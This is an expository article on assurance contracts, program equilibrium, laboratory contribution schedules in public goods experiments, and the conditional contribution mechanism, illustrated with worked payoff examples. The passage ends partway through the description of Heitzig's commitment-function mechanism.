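# Assurance contracts, matching pledges and smart contracts as conditional commitments among many parties

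## Public goods, conditional promises and programs that read each other

A conditional commitment is a binding promise to act in a specified way if others meet a specified condition. Backers make one on a crowdfunding site that charges them only if pledges reach a target. Donors make one when they promise to match other people's gifts, as do American states when they sign a compact that takes effect only when enough states have joined. Programmers write conditional commitments as smart contracts, which are code on a blockchain (a ledger that many computers keep jointly) that holds funds and moves them when stated conditions are met. Game theorists study an idealized version, in which each party submits a computer program that can read everyone else's program before it acts.

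Most of these devices exist because of public goods. A public good, such as clean air or a flood wall, benefits everyone in a group whether or not they paid for it. Free riding means enjoying the good while leaving others to pay for it. *The Free Rider Problem*, Garrett Cullity's 2025 entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, quotes David Hume on the difficulty. Hume wrote around 1740 that two neighbours can agree to drain a meadow they share, because each sees that the project will fail if he doesn't do his part. A thousand neighbours can't, he wrote, because each looks for a pretext to leave the burden to the rest. Conditional commitments are meant to put each member of a large group in the position of one of the two neighbours, whose contribution decides whether the project succeeds.

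### Five players and a pot

Five players hold 10 points each. Each decides, without seeing the others' choices, how many points to put into a common pot and how many to keep. Every point in the pot pays 0.6 points to each of the five, whether or not they contributed. Economists call that 0.6 the marginal per capita return: what each member of the group gets back when somebody contributes one unit. A player who contributes c points, when the pot holds T points in all, ends with

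10 − c + 0.6 × T

A point in the pot is worth 3 points to the group (five times 0.6), so the group gains from every contribution. The contributor gets back only 0.6 and is 0.4 poorer. Here is the choice between giving everything and keeping everything, as one player faces it:

| Others who give all 10 points | Payoff from giving 10 | Payoff from keeping 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 10 |
| 1 | 12 | 16 |
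| 2 | 18 | 22 |
| 3 | 24 | 28 |
| 4 | 30 | 34 |

Keeping everything earns 4 points more than giving in every row, so it is the dominant strategy, meaning the one that does best whatever the others do. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, from which no player gains by changing alone. The only one here has all five players keeping their points and ending with 10 each. If all five gave, each would end with 30, but any one of them could get 34 by keeping instead. With two players this is the prisoner's dilemma, the standard example of a game in which self-interest leaves everyone worse off.

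In laboratory experiments, people contribute more than theory predicts. *Public Goods* (Ledyard 1993), a survey of the evidence, describes four students who get $5 each and can put any of it into a pot, which the experimenter doubles and splits equally among them. Each dollar contributed therefore returns only 50 cents to the contributor, and theory predicts that nobody will contribute. Ledyard expects total contributions of $8 to $12 out of a possible $20. But contributions usually fall when the same group plays again. In one set of experiments in the survey, they fell from 51% of the maximum in the first round to 19% in the last. That leaves a large shortfall to explain and, if possible, to fix.

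### Goods that need a minimum

Some public goods, such as a bridge, are useless until they are complete. Suppose the pot pays nothing until it holds 30 points, called the threshold or provision point. It then pays each of the five players 18 points (30 times 0.6), and any further points don't raise the payout. If the pot falls short, nobody gets points back.

With a threshold, keeping one's points is no longer the dominant strategy. *Gains from switching and evolutionary stability in multi-player matrix games* (2013) shows that when players must give all or nothing, a player gains from contributing only if that contribution brings the total up to the threshold. If exactly two others have each given 10 points, giving 10 brings a third player a return of 18. If only one other has given, or three have, giving 10 adds nothing to the player's return.

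When players can give any amount, there are two kinds of equilibrium. In one, nobody contributes, and in the other, contributions meet the threshold exactly. *Avatar Exposure and Strategic Coordination in Virtual Reality* (2026) describes both for a two-player recycling game. With five players, if each gives 6 points, everyone ends with 22 and nobody gains by giving more or less. It is also an equilibrium for three players to give 10 each, which leaves them with 18 each and the two free riders with 28 each.

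Free riding therefore persists under a threshold, mostly as a conflict over who contributes. Players who would give 6 if the others did may also keep their points because they expect the others to keep theirs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reserves the term "coordination problem" for cases where people lack information rather than common interests, and a threshold good usually involves both a lack of information and a real conflict of interest. The level of the threshold matters a good deal too. Ledyard reports an experiment by Suleiman and Rapoport in which each of the five players in a group had 5 units, and the group needed a total of 10, 15 or 20. Average contributions rose with the target, from 53% to 66% to 73% of what players held, but the share of groups that reached it fell from 85% to 80% to 39%.

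### Why the promise has to be conditional

In the earlier pot without a threshold, if one player signs an enforceable promise to give 10 points no matter what, the other four can count on 16 points each instead of 10. They still lose 0.4 points on every point they contribute, so they keep everything, and the promiser ends with 6.

Binding everybody to promises of this sort does not change the outcome. In *Price carbon — I will if you will*, MacKay, Cramton and colleagues (2015) illustrate this with a game in which ten players hold $10 each, and each gets back 20 cents for every dollar in the pot. A referee enforces all pledges, but each player still does best by pledging zero, so there is nothing to enforce. The paper compares this to letting drivers choose their own speed limits and then policing those limits strictly.

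Now suppose one of the five players promises to give 10 points if each of the other four gives 10, and nothing otherwise. If three of those four give, the last one can save 4 points on balance by keeping 10, but this cancels the promiser's gift, which was worth 6 points to each player. Keeping now pays 28 and giving pays 30, so all five giving is an equilibrium. All five keeping is also an equilibrium, so the promise has turned the dilemma into something closer to a threshold game. This works only because 0.6 is a high return. In the ten-player game with a return of 20 cents on the dollar, a player who kept $10 would save $8 on balance and lose only $2 through the cancelled gift, so a single conditional promise would be far too weak.

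MacKay and colleagues propose a stronger rule, under which the referee collects the amount of the lowest pledge from every player. If the lowest pledge among the five players is m, each ends with 10 − m + 3m, or 10 + 2m. A higher pledge can never hurt the player who makes it and may help, so pledging all 10 is safe whatever the others do. This is a large improvement on the original game, but the rule is brittle. One pledge of zero reduces everyone's contribution to zero, and if two players pledge zero, no single player can raise it by changing their pledge. The rule also assumes that all the players are already under the referee's authority, and establishing that authority is most of the problem for countries or strangers on the internet.

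### What holds people to it

If people can break a promise without penalty, making it does not change the payoffs above. The usual ways to enforce promises are law, escrow, reputation and code. A court can order payment or damages after a breach, provided somebody has enough at stake to sue. Escrow puts the money outside the payer's control until the condition is met or fails, so the payer cannot withhold it. Reputation depends on later dealings, so it is weak among people who will never meet again. Code can replace an escrow agent, but it controls only the funds or actions that somebody has handed over to it.

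*Voluntary Commitments Lead to Efficiency* (Kalai, Kalai and colleagues, 2007) points out that an ordinary contract is already a conditional commitment, since each side's duty to honour it depends on the other side's. A shop's advertisement that it will match any competitor's price is another example. This kind of cooperation is not always good for everybody. In some pricing games, matching clauses make the monopoly price the best choice for every seller, so buyers pay more.

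Enforcing conditional promises doesn't help if the conditions contradict each other. If two shops each promise to undercut the other by $50, no pair of prices satisfies both promises. If two players in a prisoner's dilemma each promise to match the other's action, both cooperating and both defecting fit the promises, so the promises don't settle the outcome. If one promises to match and the other to do the opposite, no pair of actions fits. Kalai and colleagues avoid this circularity by making each commitment depend on the other player's chosen commitment rather than on the resulting action. In their example, divorcing spouses can each hire a flexible or a tough lawyer. A flexible lawyer cooperates with another flexible lawyer and is aggressive otherwise, so one spouse's choice of lawyer can change how the other's lawyer behaves. Two flexible lawyers cooperate in a case that the spouses themselves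 would have fought out.

### Submitting programs instead of choices

Tennenholtz (2004) formalized this idea in *Program Equilibrium*. Earlier writers had come close. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, trace games played by submitted programs back to work by McAfee in 1984 and Howard in 1988. Tennenholtz started from an observation that goes back to John von Neumann: a program is both a list of instructions and a file that another program can read and compare with other files. Instead of choosing an action, each player submits a program, which can read all the other programs and then outputs the player's action.

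A program equilibrium is a set of submitted programs, each able to read the others, such that no player gains by submitting a different one. In other words, it is a Nash equilibrium of the game of choosing programs. For the five players and their pot, Tennenholtz's construction comes to this:

*If every other program is identical to this one, contribute 10. Otherwise keep 10.*

If all five players submit that text, every comparison succeeds, every program contributes, and each player ends with 30. If one player submits anything else, the other four programs detect the difference and keep their points. The deviating player then ends with 10 − 0.4c, where c is the amount their program contributes, so they get at most 10 instead of 30. In the original game, the same player could have had 34 by keeping their points while the others contributed. That is no longer possible, because the others'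 contributions now depend on the text of the player's program.

The definition covers only one deviator at a time, but in this game groups do no better. Even if four players switch together to a program that always contributes, the fifth program keeps its points and the four end with 24 each.

Five programs that always keep their points are also a program equilibrium, since no program can earn more than 10 against four that never contribute. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) proves the general version, in which every equilibrium in definite actions of the original game survives when players submit programs instead. Submitting programs also creates new equilibria, some of them unattractive. Tennenholtz proves that programs can sustain any achievable outcome that gives each player at least what that player could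 secure against the others' worst treatment. Here that minimum is 10 points. If two players give everything and three keep everything, each giver gets 12 and each free rider gets 22, so the outcome qualifies. A longer program that assigns roles by player number, and stops contributing if anyone's text differs, would sustain this unequal outcome as firmly as the fair one. The players still have to agree on which text to submit, and they may want different ones.

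The construction's other weakness is that it requires exact copies. One stray space in one player's file lowers each of the five players' scores from 30 points to 10. DiGiovanni and Clifton (2023), in *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure*, cite this as a standing criticism of such programs. Later work tests how programs behave instead of comparing their texts. Duclaux and colleagues study a program that cooperates only if it finds a proof, within a fixed length, that its opponent will cooperate with it. Two copies of this program cooperate if the permitted length is large enough, even though the rule looks circular. Another program cooperates with a small probability, and otherwise simulates its opponent and copies the result. The small probability ensures that two such programs eventually stop simulating each other. Cooper and colleagues explain that this fails with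 three players because each simulation starts nearly two more on average, so the number of simulations tends to grow without limit. They fix this by giving all the programs access to the same random numbers.

All of this assumes that the players can see the real programs and that those programs control the actions. Duclaux and colleagues count company bylaws and government constitutions as programs, alongside software. On that reading, crowdfunding terms and interstate compacts are also rough programs, which payment processors or courts carry out.

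### Questions for each device

Four questions make the practical devices comparable with one another and with program equilibrium.

- What does the condition refer to? It may be a total of pledges, the conduct of named parties, or the text of their commitments, and a total can be met while some people give nothing.
- What enforces the promise? Tennenholtz assumes a computer that runs the submitted programs faithfully, where practical devices rely on a court, an escrow account, a reputation or a blockchain.
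- What happens if the condition fails? The identical programs fall back on keeping all 10 points, whereas contributors to the threshold pot lose what they put in.
- Whose conduct stays unbound? The five programs bind all five players, but a crowdfunding pledge binds the backers and may leave the person who receives the money free to do very little with it.

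## Contribution schedules collected in the laboratory

Conditional commitments are most useful to people who would contribute if others did. To find out how common such people are, economists ask participants in a public goods game to fill in a contribution schedule, a table stating how much they will contribute for each level of others' contributions. This is one use of the strategy method, which Reinhard Selten introduced in 1967. Players say in advance what they would do in every possible situation, so the experimenter also learns about situations that rarely come up in play.

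### Two decisions and a die

The standard design comes from *Are people conditionally cooperative?* (Fischbacher, Gächter and Fehr, 2001). Four players hold 20 tokens each, and every token put into a shared pot pays 0.4 tokens to each of the four. A contributor loses 0.6 tokens on each token given, while the group gains 0.6. Before playing, all participants correctly answered ten questions about how the payoffs work.

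Each participant then made two decisions without knowing anybody else's. The first was an unconditional contribution from 0 to 20. The second was the schedule, which had 21 boxes, one for each average amount (rounded to a whole number) that the other three might contribute. The participant wrote a contribution in every box.

After everyone had finished, one participant threw a four-sided die to pick a member number. In each group, the member with that number contributed according to their schedule, and the other three contributed their unconditional amounts. Suppose those three gave 4, 6 and 8 tokens. Their average is 6, so the computer uses the fourth member's entry for 6. If that entry is 5, the pot holds 23 tokens and pays 9.2 to each player. The fourth member then ends with 24.2 tokens, compared with 27.2 if the entry had been 0.

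Participants have a reason to take both decisions seriously, since the die may make either one determine what they earn. They play only once, among strangers, so nobody can gain a reputation by filling in a generous schedule. Players who care only about their own money should write 21 zeros.

The participants were 44 undergraduates in Zurich, none of them studying economics, and they earned 27.60 Swiss francs on average (about $21 at the time). Only 13 entered zero in all 21 places of the schedule. Another 22, or half, were conditional cooperators, whose contributions rose with those of the others. Six wrote hump-shaped schedules, in which their contributions came close to matching the others' up to about 10 tokens and then fell. Of the remaining three, one gave a single token whatever the others did, and two had no clear pattern.

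Only four of the 22 conditional cooperators matched the others' average exactly. Most gave somewhat less than the others, and 11.9% of the entries in their schedules were above the others' average. Fischbacher and colleagues call this "conditional cooperation with a self-serving bias", and the bias matters a great deal when people play more than once.

### How stable the types are

The experiment first involved only 44 students in one city, but many researchers have since repeated it. In *Conditional cooperation*, Thöni and Volk (2018) pooled 17 replications with more than 7,000 participants. They first had to set common definitions, because different teams had sorted similar schedules into different types. Under their definitions, conditional cooperation is the most common pattern, free riding is frequent, and giving a fixed amount regardless of others is very rare. Conditional cooperators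 make up 62% of participants on average, according to Burton-Chellew, D'Amico and Guérin (2022) in *The Strategy Method Risks Conflating Confusion with a Social Preference*.

Individual samples vary considerably around that average. The table compares the original experiment with three later ones: a larger Zurich experiment (Fischbacher and Gächter 2009, *Social Preferences, Beliefs and the Dynamics of Free Riding*), an online experiment with Americans (Eichenseer and Moser 2019, *Conditional cooperation*), and Burton-Chellew and colleagues' own experiment.

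| Experiment | Participants | Conditional cooperators | Free riders | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fischbacher and colleagues | 44 | 50% | 30% | 20% |
| Fischbacher and Gächter | 140 | 55% | 23% | 22% |
| Eichenseer and Moser | 232 | 79% | 14% | 7% |
| Burton-Chellew and colleagues | 845 | 76% | 10% | 15% |

Some of the spread comes from differing definitions, since the last two experiments used Thöni and Volk's and the first two did not. Some may also reflect real differences between the people tested. In Russia, Herrmann and Thöni found a similar share of conditional cooperators to the one Fischbacher and colleagues had found in Switzerland, but a different mix of the other types.

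The schedules also vary much more than the types suggest. *The sophistication of conditional cooperators* (Fallucchi, Luccasen and Turocy, 2022) reports that 551 people in earlier experiments produced 397 different schedules. Only two schedules, all zeros and exact matching, came from more than a handful of people, and almost all the others came from one person each. This variety is a practical problem for any device that needs participants to submit identical conditions, as Tennenholtz's programs do.

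Most of these experiments used groups of three or four, while crowdfunding campaigns and climate agreements involve many more parties. Li and Noussair (2023), in *Conditional cooperation and group size*, had the same people fill in schedules for groups of different sizes. The share of conditional cooperators stayed about the same across sizes. Their choices also implied that they correctly expected people to cooperate more in larger groups.

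Large groups are hard to test because the die picks only one schedule per group. In a group of 30, each schedule has a 1 in 30 chance of counting, so filling it in is almost a hypothetical exercise. *Using the Strategy Method and Elicited Beliefs to Explain Group Size* (Gächter and Marino Fages, 2023) therefore also tests a version in which the schedule and the unconditional contribution are equally likely to count, however large the group. Across two studies with 936 and 1,200 people, the mix of types was similar in groups of 3, 9 and 30 and under both versions. People contributed more when the marginal per capita return was higher, mainly because they expected others to contribute more. Even the largest of these groups was far smaller than a popular crowdfunding campaign, which has thousands of backers.

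### Contributions when people act on their schedules

The self-serving bias is enough to make contributions fall when groups play repeatedly, even if most people are willing to cooperate conditionally. If four people each give 70% of what the other three gave on average in the round before, and all start at 20 tokens, they each give 14 in the second round, 9.8 in the third, 6.9 in the fourth and 0.8 in the tenth. None of the four is a free rider, and each would have kept giving 14 tokens if the others had stayed at 20.

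Exact matching avoids this decline, but only if everybody does it. Four exact matchers who all start at the same amount, whether 20 or 3, keep giving that amount. If a free rider replaces one of the four who start at 20, the remaining three match the other members' average from the previous round, so they give 13.3 in the second round, 8.9 in the third and 5.9 in the fourth. Their contributions fall slightly faster than those in the 70% group.

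Real schedules often include a positive contribution even when others give nothing, which keeps contributions from falling all the way to zero. If everyone gives *a* tokens plus a fraction *k* of the others' average, contributions settle at *a* / (1 − *k*). Fischbacher and Gächter estimated the average schedule of their 140 participants as 0.956 tokens plus 0.425 times the others' average. Starting from 8 tokens, roughly where their participants began, contributions under this rule fall to 4.4, then 2.8, then 2.1, and settle at about 1.7.

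The same 140 people also played ten rounds of the ordinary game, in groups that the experimenters reshuffled each time. In every round the players stated how much they expected the others to give. Contributions fell in all six sessions. A straight line fitted to the data runs from 7.7 tokens in the first round to 2.0 in the tenth. This fall was slower than the average schedule implies, both because people changed their expectations only partway towards what they had just seen and because they gave more than their own schedules prescribed, especially in the early rounds.

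Fischbacher and Gächter then ran simulations to find out why contributions fell. When every simulated participant gave exactly what they expected others to give, and updated those expectations as real participants did, contributions held steady. When everyone instead followed the same schedule of incomplete matching, contributions fell even though there were no free riders. The researchers therefore attribute the decline to the common wish to give a bit less than others do.

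This account assumes that people's schedules stay the same as they gain experience. Fischbacher and Gächter had participants fill in schedules before the ten rounds in half the sessions and afterwards in the other half, and found no significant difference between the two sets of schedules. *The stability of conditional cooperation*, which uses a simpler game with three possible contributions, gives this assumption less support. It concludes that changing beliefs alone can't explain the decline in contributions.

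A rival explanation is that people misunderstand the game at first and gradually learn that they earn more by keeping their tokens. Most experiments show players both what others gave and what they earned, so either kind of information could be causing the decline in contributions. Burton-Chellew and Guérin (2022), in *Self-interested learning is more important than fair-minded conditional cooperation in public-goods games*, separated the two in an experiment with 616 people in Switzerland and found that information about earnings mattered more. Burton-Chellew and West, in *Payoff-based learning best explains the rate of decline in cooperation*, reached a similar conclusion from the rates of decline in 237 published games. But learning can't fully explain the decline. Fischbacher and Gächter point to a 1988 experiment by Andreoni in which cooperation recovered after the game restarted, and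 people who had simply learned to free ride would have had no reason to start giving again.

### Schedules written for computers

The same doubt applies to the schedules. Participants may submit a rising schedule because they want to be fair, or because they wrongly believe that when others give more, they will earn more by giving more too. That belief can be true in a game with a threshold, and participants seem to mistake the ordinary game for a game like that.

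One way to tell the two apart is to replace the other players with computers. Contributions then benefit no other person, so fairness and generosity give no reason to contribute, and anyone who understands the payoffs should enter zero in all 21 places in the schedule. Ferraro and Vossler (2010) tried this, as did Burton-Chellew, El Mouden and West (2016) in *Conditional cooperation and confusion in public-goods experiments*. About half the participants still wrote conditional schedules, the same share that Fischbacher and colleagues had found among people playing with people. Those who misunderstood how to maximize their income also tended to cooperate more. The usual control questions did not guarantee that people understood the game, so the perfect scores in Zurich are weaker evidence of understanding than they seem.

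These two studies were small, with samples of 40 and 72, and had to compare their participants with different people in other experiments. Burton-Chellew and colleagues had 845 people fill in one schedule for human partners and another for computers that contributed at random. Conditional cooperators made up 76% of participants with human partners and 69% with computers. Average contributions to computers were 89% as large as those to humans. Only 7% of participants did what a fair-minded person who understood the game would do, which was to cooperate conditionally with people and give computers nothing. Even when the boxes for computers already contained zeros, 70% of participants changed some of them.

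People may follow habits of cooperation even when they play with a machine. Burton-Chellew and colleagues accept this, but reply that such habits could misfire just as easily in a one-off game with anonymous strangers. Either way, the share of conditional schedules would be a poor measure of how many people want to match others at a cost to themselves.

Katuščák and Miklánek (2022), in *What drives conditional cooperation in public good games?*, estimated how much different motives contribute to conditional cooperation, using only human players. Each participant filled in several schedules, and each one after the first removed one more possible motive. In the first, the other members chose their own contributions, as in the original design. In the second, their contributions were copied from choices made by people outside the group, so there was no kindness to repay. In the third, a computer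 generated the contributions at random, so there was no example to follow. In the last, participants responded to random numbers unrelated to what the others gave, so matching them could not reduce inequality either.

The last schedule still rose steeply. Comparing the average slopes, Katuščák and Miklánek attributed about two thirds of conditional cooperation to leftover causes such as confusion and anchoring (being swayed by an irrelevant number). They attributed a quarter to dislike of unequal payoffs, a tenth to conformity, and almost nothing to reciprocity. When they gave the first and last versions to separate groups of people, the leftover share was 59% overall and 45% among those who showed a strong understanding of the instructions. They estimate that at least 40% of conditional cooperation is unrelated to social motives.

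### What survives the objection

In *Confusion cannot explain cooperative behavior in public goods games*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2024) tried to remove confusion by requiring participants to pass a quiz before proceeding. By their measure, only 2.5% to 4% misunderstood the game afterwards. They conclude that social preferences drive contributions to humans, and suggest that social norms may explain contributions to computers.

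Strømland, Koppel and colleagues (2024), in *Confusion remains an important issue in public goods game experiments*, object to how Wang and colleagues measured confusion. Wang and colleagues had asked how much a player should contribute to earn the most when the others have given 30 units in total (the answer is nothing). The 2016 experiment had asked whether the best amount depends on what others contribute (it doesn't). In one of Wang and colleagues' two studies, 74% got this second question wrong after passing the quiz. A player may know that giving nothing pays best once the others have given 30, yet still believe that their own contribution can influence the others within the same round. Fosgaard and Wengström (2024), in *Insufficient evidence to conclude that confusion cannot explain cooperative behavior*, add that there was no comparison group with the older, lighter instructions,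 so nobody can tell what effect the quiz had. Wang and colleagues, in their *Reply to Strømland et al.*, maintain that experimenters should minimize confusion rather than use it to explain cooperation. That is sensible advice for future experiments, but it doesn't address the 74% who got the second question wrong.

Granulo, Kerschreiter and Kocher (2023), in *Cooperation and confusion in public goods games*, told some participants which strategies maximize their own income and which maximize the group's. This had no statistically significant effect on their schedules. If people wrote rising schedules only because they didn't know that contributing nothing would earn them the most, telling them should have flattened the schedules.

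The most convincing reply comes from Fallucchi and colleagues, who changed the game instead of the instructions. Alongside the standard game, they used three others in which players earn the most by giving something. In one, the best amount is always 7 tokens. In another, it rises from 4 to 11 as the others give more, and in the third it falls from 9 to 4. Giving less than the best amount leaves everybody worse off, including the giver. People who match others without thinking would still give 2 tokens when the others average 2. Most of the strong conditional cooperators, who match others' giving exactly or nearly so in the standard game, instead matched only when it made the group better off, and otherwise gave the amount that earned them the most. People who were confused about the payoffs are unlikely to have done this.

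But these strong conditional cooperators are only about a quarter of the participants. We learn much less from the result about the larger number whose schedules rise more gently, and those are the schedules that lead to decline. Eichenseer and Moser's comparison suggests that many of them are not firmly cooperative. They also had their participants play a two-person prisoner's dilemma in which the second mover responds to the first, which takes three questions instead of 22. Of those who cooperated conditionally in this simpler game, 93% also wrote conditional schedules in the four-person game. But of the 78 who never cooperated in the two-person game, 44 wrote conditional schedules in the four-person one. Eichenseer and Moser consider confusion as one explanation, since the simpler game leaves less room for it.

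A reasonable reading is that a substantial minority of people really want to match others, but that the headline figure of 60% to 80% is too high. Willingness to match also varies with the payoffs. In *Social Preferences and the Variability of Conditional Cooperation*, Baader, Gächter and colleagues found that second movers in two-person games cooperate conditionally more often when defecting gains them less and when it hurts the first mover more. Most of their participants placed a positive weight on other people's payoffs. Real pledging devices change the payoffs, so the shares measured in Zurich may not apply to them.

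### How far a schedule resembles a program

A contribution schedule is a simple reaction function, a rule that maps others' actions to one's own. Like the programs players submit in Tennenholtz's model, it is a complete plan that covers every case that can arise. The player fixes it in advance, and a computer carries it out without letting the player back out.

A contribution schedule uses far less information than a program, however. It depends only on the rounded average of the other three members' contributions, so it gives the same response whether all three give 6 or one gives 18 and two give nothing. A program can treat someone who gives 6 unconditionally differently from someone who gives 6 because others do.

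The experiment also applies only one schedule in each group, to three fixed contributions, which avoids the circularity of promises that refer to each other. Making all the schedules binding at once would require another rule, because if all four members exactly matched the others, any common contribution from 0 to 20 would satisfy their schedules.

At a return of 0.4, a single player's schedule would be too weak to make full contribution worthwhile for the others, even if they knew its terms. Under the harshest possible schedule, the player gives 20 tokens if the other three average 20 and nothing otherwise. If everyone gives 20, each player ends with 32. If one of the other three keeps all 20 tokens, the pot falls to 40, but that player ends with 36.

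In the experiment, the other three players choose their contributions without seeing the schedule, so it can't influence them, and its writer has no reason to include a threat or a promise. This is the largest difference from program equilibrium, where the threat to withhold contributions works because the other players know about it. Laboratory schedules record how people want to respond to what others have already given. The same people might write quite different schedules if the others could read them first.

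## Binding schedules played against each other: the conditional contribution mechanism

The conditional contribution mechanism makes everybody's schedule binding at once. When the promises are consistent with several outcomes, it selects the one with the largest contributions. Players know this rule in advance, so they can use their promises as offers and threats.

### The largest group that fits every message

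Reischmann (2015), in *Conditional vs. Voluntary Contribution Mechanism*, ran the first experiment on the simplest version of the mechanism. It used the five-player game from the opening example, with 10 points each and a return of 0.6, but players had to give all 10 points or none. Each player submitted a number from 0 to 5, meaning "I will contribute if at least this many of the others do". A 0 meant contributing regardless, and a 5 meant refusing, since there were only four others.

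A computer then finds the largest group of contributors that violates nobody's condition. In a group of *k* contributors, each member has *k* − 1 fellow contributors, so the group is possible only if at least *k* players sent a number below *k*. The computer takes the largest such *k*, and everyone whose number is below *k* contributes.

Suppose the five messages are 2, 2, 2, 4 and 5.

- Five contributors would require all five numbers to be 4 or less, but one player sent 5.
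- Four contributors would require four numbers of 3 or less, and there are only three.
- Three contributors require three numbers of 2 or less, and there are exactly three.

The three players who sent 2 therefore contribute and end with 18 points each. The other two keep their points and end with 28 each.

These messages would also fit an outcome in which nobody contributes, because no player's condition would then hold. Both outcomes are fixed points, meaning that each player does what their rule prescribes given the others' actions. There is always a single largest fixed point, because if two different groups of contributors both fit the messages, merging them gives each member at least as many fellow contributors as before, so the merged group fits too.

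Unlike Tennenholtz's programs, the players' messages don't have to be identical. If four players send 4 and the fifth sends 3, all five still contribute. In *The binary conditional contribution mechanism for public good provision in dynamic settings*, Reischmann and Oechssler (2018) word the messages so that players count themselves, and "at least three others" becomes "at least four in total".

### Many equilibria, good and bad

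With *k* contributors, each contributor ends with 6*k* points and each free rider with 10 + 6*k*. If all five players send 4, they all contribute, and anyone who switches to 5 cancels every contribution and gets 10 points instead of 30. This is a Nash equilibrium, but so are everyone sending 5 and the messages 2, 2, 2, 5, 5. In the last case, a contributor who withdraws cancels the other two contributions and falls from 18 points to 10, while a free rider who joins falls from 28 to 24.

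Reischmann gives the general result that an outcome can be a Nash equilibrium if and only if it leaves nobody worse off than if no one contributed. In this game, that rules out only outcomes where one person contributes alone, so the theory predicts almost nothing about a one-off game.

An outcome is Pareto efficient if no other outcome makes someone better off without making anyone else worse off. An outcome with three contributors is inefficient, because all five players would get 30 points if everyone contributed, instead of 18 or 28. An outcome with four contributors is efficient, because the free rider would lose 4 points by contributing. The inefficient equilibria are therefore those in which nobody, two people or three people contribute. Whether a group gets stuck in one depends on how players change their messages over time.

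### Changes that cannot backfire

Reischmann assumes that players who meet repeatedly switch only to messages that are both better responses and unexploitable. A better response leaves the player at least as well off as before if the others repeat their last messages. An unexploitable message never leaves the player both contributing and worse off than before, whatever the others send next.

If one of the two outsiders in the equilibrium 2, 2, 2, 5, 5 changes from 5 to 4, contributions stay the same at first, because the other outsider still refuses. The change is safe, since a player who sends 4 contributes only when everyone does, and then gets 30 points instead of the current 28. The messages are now 2, 2, 2, 4, 5, as in the worked example. The remaining outsider can gain 2 points at once by also sending 4, and then all five contribute without having negotiated.

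This process can only settle where all five players send 4 and contribute, or where four send 3 and contribute while the fifth sends 5 and free rides. In the second case, the free rider gets 34 points and has no reason to join. A contributor who demands a fourth partner makes cooperation collapse, and one who asks for only two risks ending up in a group of three with 18 points instead of 24. So the process leads to efficient outcomes, but they may be unfair because one player can free ride forever.

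### Twenty rounds with real players

Reischmann's experiment had 195 participants, mostly students in Heidelberg, who stayed in the same groups of five for 20 rounds. Some groups used the conditional mechanism, and others played the ordinary game, in which players simply decide whether to contribute. In the full-information version, everyone earned 0.6 points per point in the pot and knew that the others did too. In the partial-information version, each player had a 20% chance of gaining nothing from the pot, and players knew only their own type.

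First-round contributions were similar with and without the mechanism, but then diverged. Over the last ten rounds, the contribution rate with full information was 93% under the mechanism and 60% in the ordinary game. With partial information, the rates were 81% and 53%, counting only players who gained from the pot. The full-information comparison includes only eight groups with the mechanism and seven without it. With full information, contributions under the mechanism rose from the first half of the experiment to the second, and every outcome in the last four rounds was efficient.

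Contributions in the partial-information groups collapsed in the final rounds, by more than in the ordinary game. Reischmann gives two reasons. In groups that had reached a stable equilibrium, some players refused to contribute, which could only cost them money and which Reischmann can explain only as a mistake. Other groups had reached an efficient outcome using messages that weren't stable. Suppose all five players send 3, so they all contribute and get 30 each. If one player switches to 5, the other four players' conditions still hold, so they keep contributing and the player who switched gets 34. If two players switch in the same round, each of the other three has only two partners instead of the required three, so nobody contributes and everyone gets 10.

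Players evidently did not follow the two tests closely. About 93% of messages with full information and 96% with partial information were better responses, but only 41% and 53% were also unexploitable, and players showed little sign of learning. The theory still predicted the groups' final outcomes well. Of the 20 groups that used the mechanism, 14 had the same outcome in at least four of the last five rounds, and all 14 outcomes were efficient. In the ordinary game, 8 of 19 groups settled this way, four of them on inefficient outcomes. The experiment is therefore good evidence that the mechanism works in small groups, but much weaker evidence that the theory correctly explains why.

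### Statements about amounts

Most contributions can vary in size. In *The conditional contribution mechanism for repeated public goods* (2022), Oechssler, Reischmann and Sofianos let players choose amounts by making statements of the form "I am willing to contribute *x* units if the total reaches *y*". Each player makes two such statements, and the outcome has to satisfy one of them.

The second statement lets players propose a better agreement without risking the one they have. Suppose the five players have settled on giving 4 points each, which leaves everyone with 18. A player with only one statement who replaced "4 if the total is 20" with "10 if the total is 50" would break the existing agreement unless the other four switched at the same time. A player with two statements can keep the old offer and add the new one. Nothing changes until all five have made the new offer, and then each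 ends with 30. The all-or-nothing game doesn't need a second statement, because only people who aren't contributing have to change their messages to improve on a bad equilibrium, and they have no agreement to lose.

In theory, players who make unexploitable better responses still eventually reach efficient outcomes. In the accompanying experiment with full information, almost 80% of outcomes were efficient, compared with 92% in Reischmann's simpler game.

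*Solving Dilemma Games with Evolving Conditional Commitments* (Oechssler 2026) extends the two-statement mechanism to a much wider class of games. A game qualifies if larger contributions by others never hurt a player and some outcome is better than one of its Nash equilibria for everyone who cares what the others do. This covers overfishing, competition between firms (leaving consumers aside) and games like the threshold pot, where a good equilibrium exists but the players may not reach it. Contributions can also have several parts. For example, a country might offer emission cuts, money for climate adaptation and a ban on deforestation as one package, on condition that others offer enough of each.

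This version is also meant to prevent backsliding. After each round, the mechanism replaces each player's two statements with a single one that matches the outcome just chosen, and shows the group only these revised statements. Players can change them in the next round. But if no outcome satisfies at least one statement from every player, everyone returns to the original bad equilibrium, so anyone who offers less than before risks the whole agreement.

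Oechssler proves that unexploitable better responses again lead to efficient outcomes. The proof assumes that players treat the revised statements as a forecast of what the others will do next, an assumption that Oechssler calls new and crucial. It doesn't establish how long the process takes. Resetting the statements erases failed proposals before the other players see them, so the players have to make compatible proposals in the same round. With many players and complicated packages, this might take a very long time. Oechssler accepts that the process may be slow in some games and suggests choosing the largest total whenever contributions are single numbers. The only field test mentioned so far is a small Ukraine fundraiser called "Your contribution squared", which used a related rule.

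### Whole schedules and the core

Heitzig (2025), in *Provision of Public Goods via Unilateral but Mutually Conditional Commitments*, goes back to something very like the schedules from the laboratory. Each player submits a commitment function, which gives the most that player will contribute for every combination of the others' contributions. In symbols, player *i* submits a function *c*ᵢ, and a set of contributions *a* is feasible if

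*a*ᵢ ≤ *c*ᵢ(*a*₋ᵢ) for every player *i*,

where *a*₋ᵢ stands for the contributions of everyone else. The mechanism then selects the largest feasible set.

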